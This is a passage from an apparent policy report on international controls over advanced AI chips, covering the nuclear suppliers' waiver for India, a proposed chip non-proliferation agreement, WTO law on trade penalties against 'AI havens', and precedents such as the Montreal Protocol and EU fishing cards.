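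In 2011 the suppliers tightened one part of the deal by barring sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the NPT, one of the conditions they had failed to write into the waiver. According to The Hindu, India complained that its exemption had involved "reciprocal commitments" and that its partners should honour theirs. So a group can limit an exemption later, at least for goods that none of its members particularly wants to sell.

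India then applied to join the group itself in May 2016, and Pakistan applied the same month. Carnegie Endowment (2016) argued that India's steps had been enough for an exemption but not for membership, and noted that Washington had never made its support conditional on stronger commitments, such as ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests. China led the opposition at that year's meeting in Seoul. In January 2019 it insisted that India sign the NPT first, according to NTI. President Joe Biden repeated American support in 2021, but India is still not among the group's 48 participating governments. As a member, India could veto changes to the rules, including any attempt to end its own exemption or to admit Pakistan.

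China, meanwhile, kept selling reactors to Pakistan. When it joined the NSG in 2004, one reactor was already running at Chashma and China had agreed to supply a second. It later supplied two more there and two much larger ones at Karachi, and work on a fifth at Chashma began at the end of 2024. The IAEA inspects these reactors, but Pakistan does not allow full-scope inspection, and the group never granted a waiver for the sales. China argued that an agreement with Pakistan from before 2004 covered the later sales. Other members disputed this but could do nothing, because the guidelines are not binding and China could block any collective response.

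The Indian waiver weakened the American objection to China's nuclear trade with Pakistan. The United States had just spent three years winning an exception for its own partner, so it was badly placed to insist that China apply the rule strictly to Pakistan. The waiver did not start the trade, however, and China did not rely on it as its legal justification.

### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

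*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes applying the same model to AI. Under its "Secure Chips Agreement", members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that an International AI Agency had found compliant with its safety rules. A state that later complied could buy them again. Belfield expects members to refuse to supply a "compute haven", which he compares to a tax haven, because such a haven would threaten their security and undercut companies that follow the rules.

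He would build the agreement in four phases. Exporting states would first give each advanced chip a unique number and record its sales in a register, which could start with reports from only six companies. They would then audit samples of chips and hold the last recorded owner of any missing chip responsible. Next they would require security features in the chips, such as location checks. They would withhold chips from states outside the system only in the final phase.

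Belfield acknowledges that such an agreement would encourage smuggling and could antagonise China. Many states complain that the NPT divides the world into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it, and the agreement could attract the same complaint. He expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access. They are also the customers most likely to seek an exemption like the one India won, and the UAE already gets favourable terms from Washington.

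The coalition would have an advantage over the nuclear suppliers because fewer companies can make what it controls. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods the NSG controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. India survived the nuclear ban by mining some of its own uranium and designing its own reactors, but a small AI haven could not make its own advanced chips. Fewer suppliers also means fewer governments to keep in agreement, but the coalition would depend more on each of them, including the United States, which has the most control over AI chips and led the campaign to exempt India.

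A reactor needs new fuel every year or two, so its suppliers keep some leverage long after construction. Chip suppliers have less of this leverage. Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones quickly make them uncompetitive. But the earlier example of a haven cut off from new chips suggests that having older chips matters little if the haven only wants to exceed a fixed training limit.

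The problem of freed uranium has a close equivalent in computing. Imagine a state with 40,000 uninspected chips that run banking software and answer users' queries. The coalition sells it another 40,000 for this work and inspects them closely. The state moves all its lawful work to the new chips and uses the old ones for prohibited training. At the rate used earlier, the old chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a week. The inspectors could report accurately on the new chips and still miss the violation. An AI agreement would therefore need full-scope inspection too, covering every large data centre in the buyer's territory, whoever supplied the chips.

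That would be difficult with current tools. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assesses 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, are the least developed. Ansari cites one estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to get into enough chips. The total is five and a half to eight years, and Ansari warns that chip production may not stay concentrated much longer than that. In the meantime, inspectors could count chips and check electricity use and customer records, but a data centre can switch from lawful to prohibited work far more quickly than a country can build a reprocessing plant.

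The coalition will probably face requests for exemptions before these tools are ready. It could grant them for one year at a time and require a consensus to renew them, so any single member could end an exemption. If India's waiver had worked this way, New Zealand alone could have ended it after an Indian nuclear test. But a buyer would hesitate to spend $3 billion on chips if one government could stop further deliveries the following year. The coalition could reduce that risk by limiting the annual vote to new sales and guaranteeing spare parts for chips already delivered unless inspectors found a violation.

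## Does trade law permit penalties on AI havens?

Trade law has an exception for nuclear materials, which gave the suppliers' refusal to sell uranium to India a clear legal basis, but no such exception for AI chips. Most states that could become havens belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules protect their trade with other members whether or not they have joined an AI agreement. Almost any trade penalty on a haven would break one of those rules, so it would be legal only if the coalition could use an exception.

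### Which rule each penalty would meet

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services. Both require most-favoured-nation treatment, which means a member must give every other member the best treatment it gives any country. If Japan lets Canadian firms buy a chip without a licence, it must normally let Malaysian firms do the same.

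| Penalty | Rules it would meet | Would it break them? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on chip exports to the haven | GATT Article XI (no export bans), Article I (most-favoured-nation) | Yes |
| Ban on imported goods made with uncertified AI | GATT Article XI or III, depending on the wording, and Article I | Probably |
| Refusal of computing or AI services from the haven | GATS Article II (most-favoured-nation), and Articles XVI and XVII where the member has made commitments | Depends on the commitments and on whether the services are "like" |

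Article XI forbids members to ban or restrict exports or imports, except through duties and other charges. A GATT panel applied it to semiconductors in 1988, after Japan had agreed with the United States to stop Japanese chipmakers from selling cheaply in other countries. The panel found a breach even though Japan had relied on pressure from officials instead of a law. A coalition would therefore do little to avoid Article XI by pressing Nvidia to boycott a haven without a law requiring it. A licence requirement that applies only to named countries, like the American rule of November 2026, also needs an exception to be lawful.

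The wording of a ban matters more for goods made with uncertified AI, such as a medicine designed by a model trained in a haven. A ban that applies only to imports comes under Article XI. If members apply the same rule to goods made at home, Article III requires them to treat imports no worse than similar domestic goods. If they accept a medicine from one country but reject the same medicine from another, they risk violating Article I. The two medicines may be chemically identical, which makes it hard to argue that they are different products.

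Under the GATS, most-favoured-nation treatment applies to nearly all services, but a member has to open its market only in the services on its own list of commitments. A state that has promised free access to foreign data-processing firms would find it hard to justify banning computing services from a haven. In a 2005 ruling on American restrictions on online gambling, the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, treated a ban on remote supply as a quota of zero. A state with no such commitment could shut out all foreign computing services but could not single out one member's. The GATS protects foreign sellers, so it would give much less protection to customers in a haven who wanted to buy cloud services from the coalition.

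### The general exceptions and the shrimp case

Article XX of the GATT permits otherwise unlawful measures that serve certain purposes, such as protecting human life or enforcing a member's own regulations. Article XIV of the GATS has a similar list. Under both articles, a member still must not apply such a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where similar conditions prevail, or use it as a disguised restriction on trade.

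The leading case on this second test is the WTO's *United States – Import Prohibition of Certain Shrimp* (1998). The United States required its shrimp boats to fit their nets with a device that lets sea turtles escape, and it banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting turtles in a similar way. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. The Appellate Body accepted that the ban served conservation, one of the permitted purposes, but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. American officials required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme, even where conditions differed, and rejected shrimp caught with the right device if it came from an uncertified country. They had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had not negotiated seriously with the four complainants. They gave Caribbean countries three years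 to adapt but gave others four months. Countries that were denied certification got no hearing, written reasons or appeal.

The United States kept the ban but applied it differently. It began to accept programmes that worked as well as its own and offered talks to the countries it had neglected. Malaysia argued that this was not enough without a treaty. The Appellate Body disagreed in the WTO's second *United States* report on shrimp (2001), because the United States had made serious efforts to negotiate in good faith.

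A WTO member can therefore make trade depend on another government's policy. An AI coalition would have to offer to negotiate with the haven before penalising it, and accept other effective ways of controlling training. The haven might argue that its lawful data centres should still be able to buy chips, just as shrimp caught using turtle excluder devices should have been able to enter the United States. The coalition could answer that chips sold for lawful work would free others for prohibited training, as uranium imported for India's civilian reactors could free its own uranium for weapons.

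The coalition's legal defense of a penalty would also depend on the purpose it claimed. Mexico taxed soft drinks made with sweeteners other than cane sugar, and said the tax was meant to make the United States keep its promises under their free trade agreement. In 2006 the Appellate Body ruled that the exception for enforcing laws covers a member's own laws, not another state's treaty obligations. A coalition therefore could not use this exception to defend a penalty meant to make a haven obey the AI agreement, but it could use it to defend a penalty that stops its own developers from evading domestic limits by renting chips abroad.

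### Argentina's list of uncooperative countries

Argentina made a similar argument about its own taxpayers, and the resulting dispute is the closest precedent for penalties on a listed haven. Delimatsis and Hoekman (2018), in *National Tax Regulation, Voluntary International Standards, and the GATS*, cite an estimate that Argentines held $210 billion offshore in 2015, of which they had declared $30 billion. A 2013 Argentine decree classified countries as cooperative or non-cooperative on tax. A country counted as cooperative if it had an agreement to share tax information with Argentina and did so, or if it had begun to negotiate one.

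Panama, which Argentina had treated as uncooperative for years, challenged eight measures. Four concerned tax, according to the WTO's *Argentina – Measures Relating to Trade in Goods and Services* (2016). Argentina taxed interest paid to foreign lenders at 35 percent, but it applied that rate to only 43 percent of a payment to a bank in a cooperative country and to the whole payment if the bank was in an uncooperative one. The tax on $1 million of interest was therefore $150,500 for a bank in a cooperative country and $350,000 for a bank in an uncooperative one. Officials also presumed that money arriving from an uncooperative country was undeclared income unless the recipient proved otherwise. They applied special pricing rules to transactions with firms there, and let Argentine companies deduct expenses owed to those firms only after paying them.

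The other four measures restricted access to Argentine markets. Firms from uncooperative countries faced extra requirements to sell reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or register a branch. Brokers faced extra requirements to trade for customers in those countries, and investors from those countries needed the central bank's permission to buy foreign currency and take their money home.

In January 2014, after the case had begun, Argentina moved Panama to the cooperative list. Panama had no information agreement with Argentina and denied that it was negotiating one.

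The WTO panel found in September 2015 that all eight measures breached most-favoured-nation treatment. Argentina defended six of them as ways to enforce its laws, and the panel agreed that they were designed and necessary for that purpose. But they failed the test against arbitrary discrimination, because Argentina gave the better treatment to countries that shared no information with it. For the measures on reinsurance and the capital market, Argentina relied on a separate exception for prudential regulation, which protects investors and the financial system. The panel rejected this defence because it found no rational link between the measures and that aim. It dismissed Panama's other claims, including one that three of the tax measures favoured Argentine firms. *WTO Panel Report on Argentine "Sanctions" Against Panama Tax Haven* (2015) notes that the panel read the prudential exception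 broadly, and that Argentina lost on it only because of how it ran the list.

In April 2016 the Appellate Body reversed the finding of a breach. Most-favoured-nation treatment applies only between "like" services, meaning services that compete. The panel had presumed that banks in the two groups of countries were alike because Argentina treated them differently according to their country. But the panel had also accepted that a country's place on the list depended on its tax rules and not on its location alone, so the Appellate Body said it should have examined whether the services competed. Argentina had offered evidence that tax havens that agree to share information lose customers to havens that have not agreed, much as Johannesen and Zucman found with bank deposits.

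The Appellate Body also ruled that a government's reasons for regulating do not count in deciding whether it treats a foreign service less favourably, so coalition members would have to raise their reasons under the exceptions. It upheld the panel's finding that the six measures were necessary to enforce Argentine law.

Argentina thus avoided an order to change its measures, but the Appellate Body did not find its list lawful. Third World Network reported that the Appellate Body took no view on whether the services were alike. Delimatsis and Hoekman were surprised that Argentina had not appealed the finding of arbitrary discrimination. They think the Appellate Body reached the right result for the wrong reasons. In their view, the dispute was about enforcing Argentine law against Argentine taxpayers, so it should have been decided under the exceptions. They also regret that the ruling left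 unclear how far a government can protect itself by following an international standard. Panama was still under FATF monitoring during the case, but so was Argentina until October 2014.

The United States, a third party in the dispute, saw the problem as Panama's place on the list. The US Trade Representative's *Third Participant Oral Statement of the United States of America* (2016) argued that the panel had objected to uneven treatment within a group, not to treating the two groups differently. Panama also complained that countries such as Cyprus and Hong Kong were still classed as uncooperative although they had begun negotiations, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper.

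An AI coalition should therefore take a state off its list only when that state meets the published criteria. Argentina may have hoped to weaken Panama's complaint by upgrading Panama's status, but the upgrade became the main evidence against the list. Sparing allies would be just as dangerous, because if the coalition penalised a small Caribbean host but not a Gulf state with the same kind of data centre, the Caribbean state could make Panama's argument. The coalition should also be ready for a ruling that havens and lawful hosts supply "like" services. Only a barred developer is sure to see a difference between them, and an ordinary business may not care which one it rents chips from.

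### The security exception

Article XXI of the GATT, whose text the Jean Monnet Program (2025) reproduces in a casebook, contains no test against arbitrary discrimination. Paragraph (a) lets a member withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, which could protect the intelligence behind a listing. Paragraph (b) allows any action that a member "considers necessary" to protect those interests, in three situations:

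- The action relates to fissionable materials, such as uranium.
- It relates to trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment.
- The member takes it in time of war or "other emergency in international relations".

Paragraph (c) covers obligations under the United Nations Charter. The GATS has nearly the same exception.

AI chips might fall under the military clause if the haven's armed forces used the data centre, but the military connection would be weak for an ordinary commercial site. A coalition would more often have to rely on the emergency clause, which no panel had interpreted before 2019.

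Ukraine brought the first case. From January 2016, Russia barred it from sending goods to Kazakhstan by road or rail directly across their shared border, as the WTO's *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019) records. Russia argued that invoking the security exception removed the panel's jurisdiction. The panel disagreed, and Mayer Brown's *WTO Issues Ruling in Russia* (2019) describes this as the first decision on the point. The panel held that a panel must decide for itself whether an emergency exists, and defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not qualify. The panel let Russia decide what its security interests were and what was necessary to protect them, as long as it acted in good faith and the measures had some plausible connection to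 the emergency. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine clearly met the definition.

The next panel, in *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020), applied the same wording, which also appears in the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. The panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's 2017 break in relations with Qatar was an emergency, and that it could justify measures that kept the Qatari broadcaster beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it saw no plausible connection between the emergency and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service that copied beIN's broadcasts and also harmed rights holders from other countries.

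Two sets of rulings in December 2022 made the clause harder to use. The United States had imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium, citing global excess production capacity. The panels that reviewed the tariffs held that an emergency must be at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that excess capacity did not meet that standard. Another panel examined an American rule requiring goods from Hong Kong to be labelled "China". It took American concerns about human rights there seriously but did not find a breakdown, or near-breakdown, in relations, partly because trade and co-operation continued in other areas.

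The United States rejects this line of cases, arguing that the words "which it considers" govern all of paragraph (b), so a member alone decides whether there is an emergency. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, by lawyers at the firm Akin, argues that neither the text nor the negotiating history supports this reading. The panels seem to have the better argument, because the three situations would not limit members if each could decide for itself whether it was in one.

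A Security Council resolution would let the coalition avoid this dispute. If the Council required states to stop supplying chips to a haven, members that did so would be carrying out a Charter obligation and could rely on paragraph (c) without proving an emergency. The resolution could also order the haven to stop the training, and that order would bind the haven even though it had never joined the AI agreement. Neither a resolution that only encouraged states to act nor the AI agreement itself would create a Charter obligation, however many states joined the agreement. Each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, so the coalition could not use this route against any of them or against a haven that one of them protects.

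### A chip ban on one listed state

Suppose the coalition stops all chip sales to a gas-exporting WTO member that has not joined the agreement and hosts a 100 MW data centre where developers carry out prohibited training. The ban would breach Article XI because it restricts exports, and Article I because other WTO members can still buy the chips.

The coalition's best defence would probably be the exception for protecting human life. A panel would weigh the importance of that aim, how much the ban contributes to it and how much trade it restricts, then ask whether a milder measure would work as well. The defence could succeed even though experts disagree about how dangerous large training runs are. In a 2001 case over France's asbestos ban, the Appellate Body said that a member may rely on a minority scientific view if it comes from qualified and respected sources. The haven would propose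 continued sales with inspections and location checks as a milder measure. The coalition could best answer this if it had already offered those terms and been refused.

The ban must also pass the test against arbitrary discrimination, so the coalition would need to have penalised comparable hosts too, given reasons for listing the haven, heard its response and told it how to get off the list. A ban that met these conditions would have a reasonable chance of being upheld by a panel. However, no panel seems to have applied the exception to AI, and a panel might want much stronger evidence of danger for AI than for asbestos, which is known to cause cancer.

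The emergency clause would be a weaker defence. Trade with the haven would probably have continued normally until the ban, which would count against the coalition under the 2022 panels' reasoning. The coalition would also find it hardest to show an emergency before the data centre is complete, when it has most leverage. Its legal case would be stronger if the training later caused a crisis between governments, but by then the haven would already have its chips.

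A penalty on unrelated trade would be even harder to defend. If the coalition put a 50 percent tariff on the haven's fertiliser, it could not argue that the fertiliser had helped train a model. The tariff could protect life only by coercing the haven's government, and a chip ban would be an obvious alternative.

WTO members could settle the matter in advance by granting a waiver. They granted one in 2003 to allow bans on trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the Kimberley Process, a scheme to keep rebel groups from financing wars with diamonds. A waiver formally needs the support of three-quarters of members, but the WTO normally decides by consensus, so a would-be haven could try to block it. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricts trade with non-parties without a waiver, and no one has challenged it at the WTO.

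### What a ruling is worth

Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, explain that members can enforce WTO rules through the organization's dispute system. That system has not worked fully since December 2019, when the Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear appeals because the United States had refused to approve new ones. A government that loses before a panel can now prevent the ruling from taking legal effect by appealing it. Saudi Arabia did this in 2020, and the United States did so in January 2023 with the rulings on steel and Hong Kong. An adverse ruling might not have changed American policy even if it had taken effect. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a blog post, predicted that the United States would be unlikely to comply if it lost the steel case. Negotiators have tried to restore appeals, but an earlier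 version of Akin's article reported that the American view of the security exception had become an obstacle.

Small states gained little from winning cases even when the appeals system worked. Antigua won its case over online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate against $21 million of American trade a year, but the United States still did not open its market. A small AI haven that won a case over chips would also have little power to retaliate.

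Some coalition members would be more exposed to WTO rulings than others. The European Union, China, Japan, Singapore and some other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. A haven in this group could therefore get a final ruling against an EU ban, while the United States could defend the same ban indefinitely. Governments that take WTO rules seriously might also hesitate to join a penalty that their own lawyers thought unlawful. For a coalition that needs Dutch, Japanese and South Korean suppliers to act together, keeping the support of their governments may be the main practical benefit of staying within the law.

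In December 2022, China requested WTO consultations, the first stage of a dispute, over American restrictions on advanced chips. It claimed that they breached the rules on export restrictions and most-favoured-nation treatment, among others. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security. Four years later, no panel appears to have ruled, and the United States added more controls in November 2026. China may have decided that a ruling would be worth little because the United States could block it. It may also want to avoid a narrow reading of the security exception, because it uses national security to justify its own export controls on rare earths.

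## Can listing work without universal membership?

Some governments will stay outside any AI agreement, and some of them will keep trading with a haven after the coalition lists it. Listing can still work if the markets the coalition controls matter enough to the haven. How much they need to matter depends on what the haven earns, what compliance would cost it, and whether a stronger state is paying it to hold out.

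### What the host has to weigh

Suppose a government considers only money. It will close a prohibited site if:

q × L > R + S + C

L is what the host would lose in a year if every market in the world penalised it, and q is the share of those markets that do, weighted by their importance to the host. R is the host's yearly income from the prohibited work, S is the aid that a protecting power gives it for holding out, and C is the yearly cost of complying, such as inspectors' salaries. Dividing R + S + C by L gives the share of markets that the coalition needs. If the result is more than 100 percent, no coalition could succeed with that penalty.

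The table applies this to three imaginary hosts. The small state has an economy the size of Trinidad and Tobago's and collects the $240 million licence fee from the earlier example of a 100 MW site. If it complied, lawful customers would take over the site, so it would lose only the fee. The energy exporter has an economy the size of the UAE's and ten such sites. A worldwide penalty would cost each host about 3.7 percent of its GDP. The 3.7 percent figure, the aid and the market shares are assumptions.

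| Millions of dollars a year | Small state, no patron | Small state with a patron | Large energy exporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if every market acted (L) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Hosting income (R) | 240 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Patron's aid (S) | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Cost of complying (C) | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Share of markets needed | 25% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Share of markets that act (q) | 60% | 60% | 10% |
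| Result | Complies | Holds out | Holds out |

In the first case, hosting income determines the outcome. The coalition can take $600 million from a state that would give up $250 million by complying, and holding out would make sense only if the licence fee exceeded $590 million. In the second case, the patron's aid determines the outcome. A patron is also likely to be one of the host's main trading partners, so its refusal to join the penalty may lower q.

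A general trade penalty could fail against the energy exporter, even though it looks like the easiest target because the coalition needs only an eighth of its markets. Suppose 90 percent of the possible loss would come from oil and gas sales, and buyers who need the fuel keep buying it. Even if every other market joined in, q would be only 10 percent, and the host would lose $2 billion to keep $2.5 billion. Refusing to sell it chips might work better, since an exporter that wants a lawful AI industry has few other places to buy them.

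The model leaves out timing. A host collects its fee during the training run, but the penalty may not hurt until a year later. The model also barely covers governments that want the trained AI for their own armies, because rental prices don't measure its military value.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its parties to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. Only 46 countries ratified it at first, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, but they included all the major producers of these chemicals.

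Parties had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in January 1993. A non-party that made no CFCs would therefore lose its supply at once, while parties could phase the chemicals out gradually. Parties also banned refrigerators, car air conditioners and some other products containing CFCs if they came from non-parties.

The ban depended on conduct as well as membership. Under the treaty text in the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 4*, the parties can exempt a non-party that meets the limits and submits data to prove it. They also treat a member that has not accepted the limits on a particular chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical. An AI coalition could copy both rules. A government with political objections to joining could then avoid penalties by allowing inspection.

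The parties to the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, but gave up the idea as impractical in 1993. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that electronics makers, for example, used CFCs as cleaning solvents, which left nothing on the product for customs officers to detect. Customs officers would have the same trouble detecting that a medicine had been designed by a prohibited AI model.

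By 1997 the protocol had 163 parties. The 24 countries still outside had about 120 million people between them, and none was a significant producer or consumer. Very few companies are known to have moved production to escape the controls. Membership became universal in 2009.

South Korea is the best evidence that the trade ban helped. Its production of the controlled chemicals rose from 36 percent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected the cost of adapting to exceed any aid it would get. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European markets. It joined in 1992.

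Despite the ban, India and China would not join without financial help. Very few developing countries apart from Mexico had joined before 1990, when the parties agreed to set up a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. They allotted it $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China joining, and membership then grew quickly. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the fund and the ban.

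Developing countries that joined also had ten extra years to make their cuts. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of the main CFCs and halons rose by 15 percent in South Korea and 95 percent in China, while it fell by 88 percent in the European Union. That was tolerable for the ozone layer, but a ten-year delay would defeat the purpose of an AI training limit.

Technological change is another possible explanation for the protocol's success. Dugoua (2021) notes that world production and consumption of CFCs fell by more than 80 percent within a decade as technology changed quickly. DuPont, the main American producer, had said in October 1986 that substitutes could be on sale within five years, given the right incentives. Many turned out to be cheap, and a government gives up little by banning a product that its factories can replace. In the model's terms, R and C were both small and shrinking.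 A developer who wants the most capable model possible has no such substitute for a large training run.

### Inspecting other countries' ships

A ship's flag state, the country that registers it, is mainly responsible for enforcing safety rules on it, but some flag states register ships cheaply and do little to check them. In 1982 fourteen European maritime authorities agreed, in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, to inspect foreign ships in their ports to a common standard. The group has since roughly doubled in size and now includes Canada. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it. They also apply the international safety conventions to ships from states that never ratified them, so a flag state cannot exempt its ships from these inspections by refusing to ratify.

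Each year the group ranks flag states as white, grey or black from three years of inspections. It takes a detention rate of 7 percent as normal and allows for chance. With N inspections, the limits are:

black: more than 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N) detentions

white: fewer than 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N) detentions

A flag state whose ships have had 100 inspections goes on the black list if 12 or more led to detention, on the white list if two or fewer did, and on the grey list otherwise. With 1,000 inspections, the limits are 84 and 56. A detention rate of 9 percent therefore puts a small fleet on the grey list and a large one on the black list, because nine detentions in 100 inspections could easily be bad luck. An AI coalition would have no such sample for a haven with a single data centre, so it would have to judge the haven on the evidence about that one site.

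Inspectors check ships from blacklisted flags more often. If they detain such a ship a third time within three years, ports throughout the region refuse it entry for at least three months. This gives owners a reason to choose a better flag and flag states that depend on registration fees a reason to improve.

Detentions fell from more than 9 percent of inspections in 2000 to under 4 percent by 2010. Ships may have become safer for other reasons, such as the scrapping of old single-hulled tankers, and some bad ships stopped visiting Europe. A study by Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff is more convincing because it followed individual ships through Swedish inspections between 1996 and 2001. It found 63 percent fewer defects at a ship's next inspection, but this measures the effect of inspecting a ship rather than black-listing its flag.

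The system has little effect on ships that never need to use a European port. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers in Asia, often under the flags of states with little capacity to supervise them. An AI coalition would face a similar limit with a host state whose customers were all outside the coalition.

### Yellow and red cards for fishing states

The European Union uses access to its fish market to press other governments. Under rules that took effect in January 2010, the European Commission warns a country that tolerates illegal fishing with a yellow card and opens talks on what it must change. If reforms do not follow, it can issue a red card. EU countries then refuse fish caught by that country's vessels, and EU vessels may not fish in its waters, as IUU Watch (2015), a site run by environmental groups, explains. ("IUU" stands for illegal, unreported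 and unregulated.)

By August 2018 the Commission had given yellow cards to 25 countries and red cards to six of them, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2018), an American foundation that supports the system. EUbusiness reported that the Commission lifted Taiwan's yellow card in 2019, after three and a half years of talks and a rewrite of Taiwan's law on distant-water fishing. At that point, only Cambodia, Comoros and St. Vincent and the Grenadines still had red cards.

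The EU gave Thailand a yellow card in April 2015, and Thailand replaced its fisheries law the same year. *EU–Third Country Dialogue on IUU Fishing* (Naiki and Rakpong 2022) traces how these reforms followed exchanges between European and Thai officials. The EU lifted the card in January 2019. In December 2024 the lower house of the Thai parliament voted to loosen the law, which suggests that some of the reform depended on continued pressure.

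Other countries also acted quickly. A report described by IUU Watch found that all four countries it studied had begun large reforms within a year of receiving a card, and that the Solomon Islands had doubled its number of fisheries officers. Oceana (2022), another campaign group, also studied four countries, but it set out to highlight cases where the cards had prompted improvement, so its results are weak evidence of how the average country responds. The EU's own auditors, a better source, found that the cards had triggered useful reform in most of the countries concerned, according to EUbusiness.

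The cards clearly changed laws and staffing, but there is much less evidence that they reduced illegal fishing. Pew reported in 2018 that Ghanaian fishermen were landing more fish than at any time in 25 years, and linked this to a fall in large-scale illegal fishing. But this was based on what fishermen said, and the Commission gave Ghana a second yellow card in 2021. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2022 that the world had missed its target of ending illegal fishing by 2020, and that illegally caught fish might still be reaching European shops. The evidence on the FATF's lists has a similar gap.

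Trinidad and Tobago shows that the threat of losing a market can be weak when little trade is at stake. The European Commission gave it a yellow card in 2016, judged its response inadequate, and issued a red card in November 2023. The country's economy depends on gas, so losing European fish sales was a minor threat. If it hosted an AI haven, a coalition would need to threaten something it valued more.

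### Why a club can suddenly grow

All three systems are meant to solve free-riding, which Nordhaus (2015) defines as enjoying a public good without contributing to its cost. A country that stays out of a climate treaty still benefits from everyone else's emissions cuts. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, high-income countries agreed to cut emissions to 5 percent below 1990 levels, but nobody penalised those that stayed out or left. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011.

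The economist Scott Barrett showed in the 1990s how trade restrictions can change this calculation. To illustrate his argument with a simple example, suppose there are 100 identical states. A state that cuts pollution pays $10, and every state, including itself, gains $1. Cutting therefore costs each state a net $9, so without a penalty each would rather leave it to others. Now suppose each state also earns 20 cents from trade with every other state, and members of the treaty stop trading with non-members.

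A state that joins loses its trade with everyone outside, and a state that stays out loses its trade with everyone inside. If n of the other 99 states are members, joining pays when:

0.20 × n − 0.20 × (99 − n) > 9

A state gains by joining only once the treaty has more than 72 members. With fewer, the treaty tends to shrink. With more, each new member increases what outsiders lose by staying out, and everyone eventually joins. Barrett also pointed out that the threat to exclude outsiders from trade has to be credible. Members lose trade too when they exclude an outsider, so they are more likely to carry out the threat when most of their trade is with one another. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least eleven states, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the substances it controlled, had ratified it.

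Trade in waste provides some real figures. Members of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste may not trade such waste with non-members unless they have an equivalent side agreement. Deltas and Thakur (2023), in *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements*, estimated what joining would do to the value of a country's waste trade at different levels of membership:

| Share of countries already in the convention | Effect of joining on a country's waste trade |
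|---|---|
| 50% | −42% |
| 60% | −26% |
| 70% | +2% |
| 80% | +54% |
| 90% | +159% |

These preliminary results are averaged over nine versions of the model, and the exact percentages are not very reliable. But the pattern matches Barrett's theory, with joining becoming worthwhile at around 70 percent membership. The percentages also count every country equally, although in AI the members' share of chips and cloud services matters far more than the number of members.

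Nordhaus proposed a "climate club" whose members would set a common minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, coalitions without penalties were stable only if they made minimal emissions cuts, but small tariffs could hold together a large club that made deep cuts. A club that demanded a higher carbon price needed a larger tariff. An AI coalition that asked hosts to give up a profitable business would likewise need a heavier penalty than one that asked only for a register of chips.

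Real treaties give the theory some support. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* examined 647 environmental treaties and found that those with more trade restrictions attracted more new members. The restrictions may not have caused this, because negotiators may put them into treaties that states already want to join. The study also describes how bans on imported tuna led Belize, Honduras, Panama, Sierra Leone and St. Vincent and the Grenadines to reform their fisheries and join the Atlantic tuna commission. But St. Vincent later received one of the EU's red cards, so joining did not make it a reliable enforcer.

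Payments may be needed as well as penalties. *Pushing the Tipping in International Environmental Agreements* (Cerda Planas, 2014) built on Barrett's model and found that neither border taxes nor technology transfers alone changed the outcome. *Side-payments*, another modelling study, found that if the benefits of cutting emissions were about three times the cost, one or two large emitters could start a climate club and pay others to join until it covered a substantial share of world emissions.

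As the coalition grows, an outsider loses more trade, but for an AI haven, unlike a polluter, the evasion premium also rises, so q and R in the model increase together. The small state without a patron complies when it can charge a fee of $240 million, but it would hold out against the same coalition if the closure of rival havens let it charge $600 million. The last few havens may therefore be harder to close than the first.

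### One host may be enough

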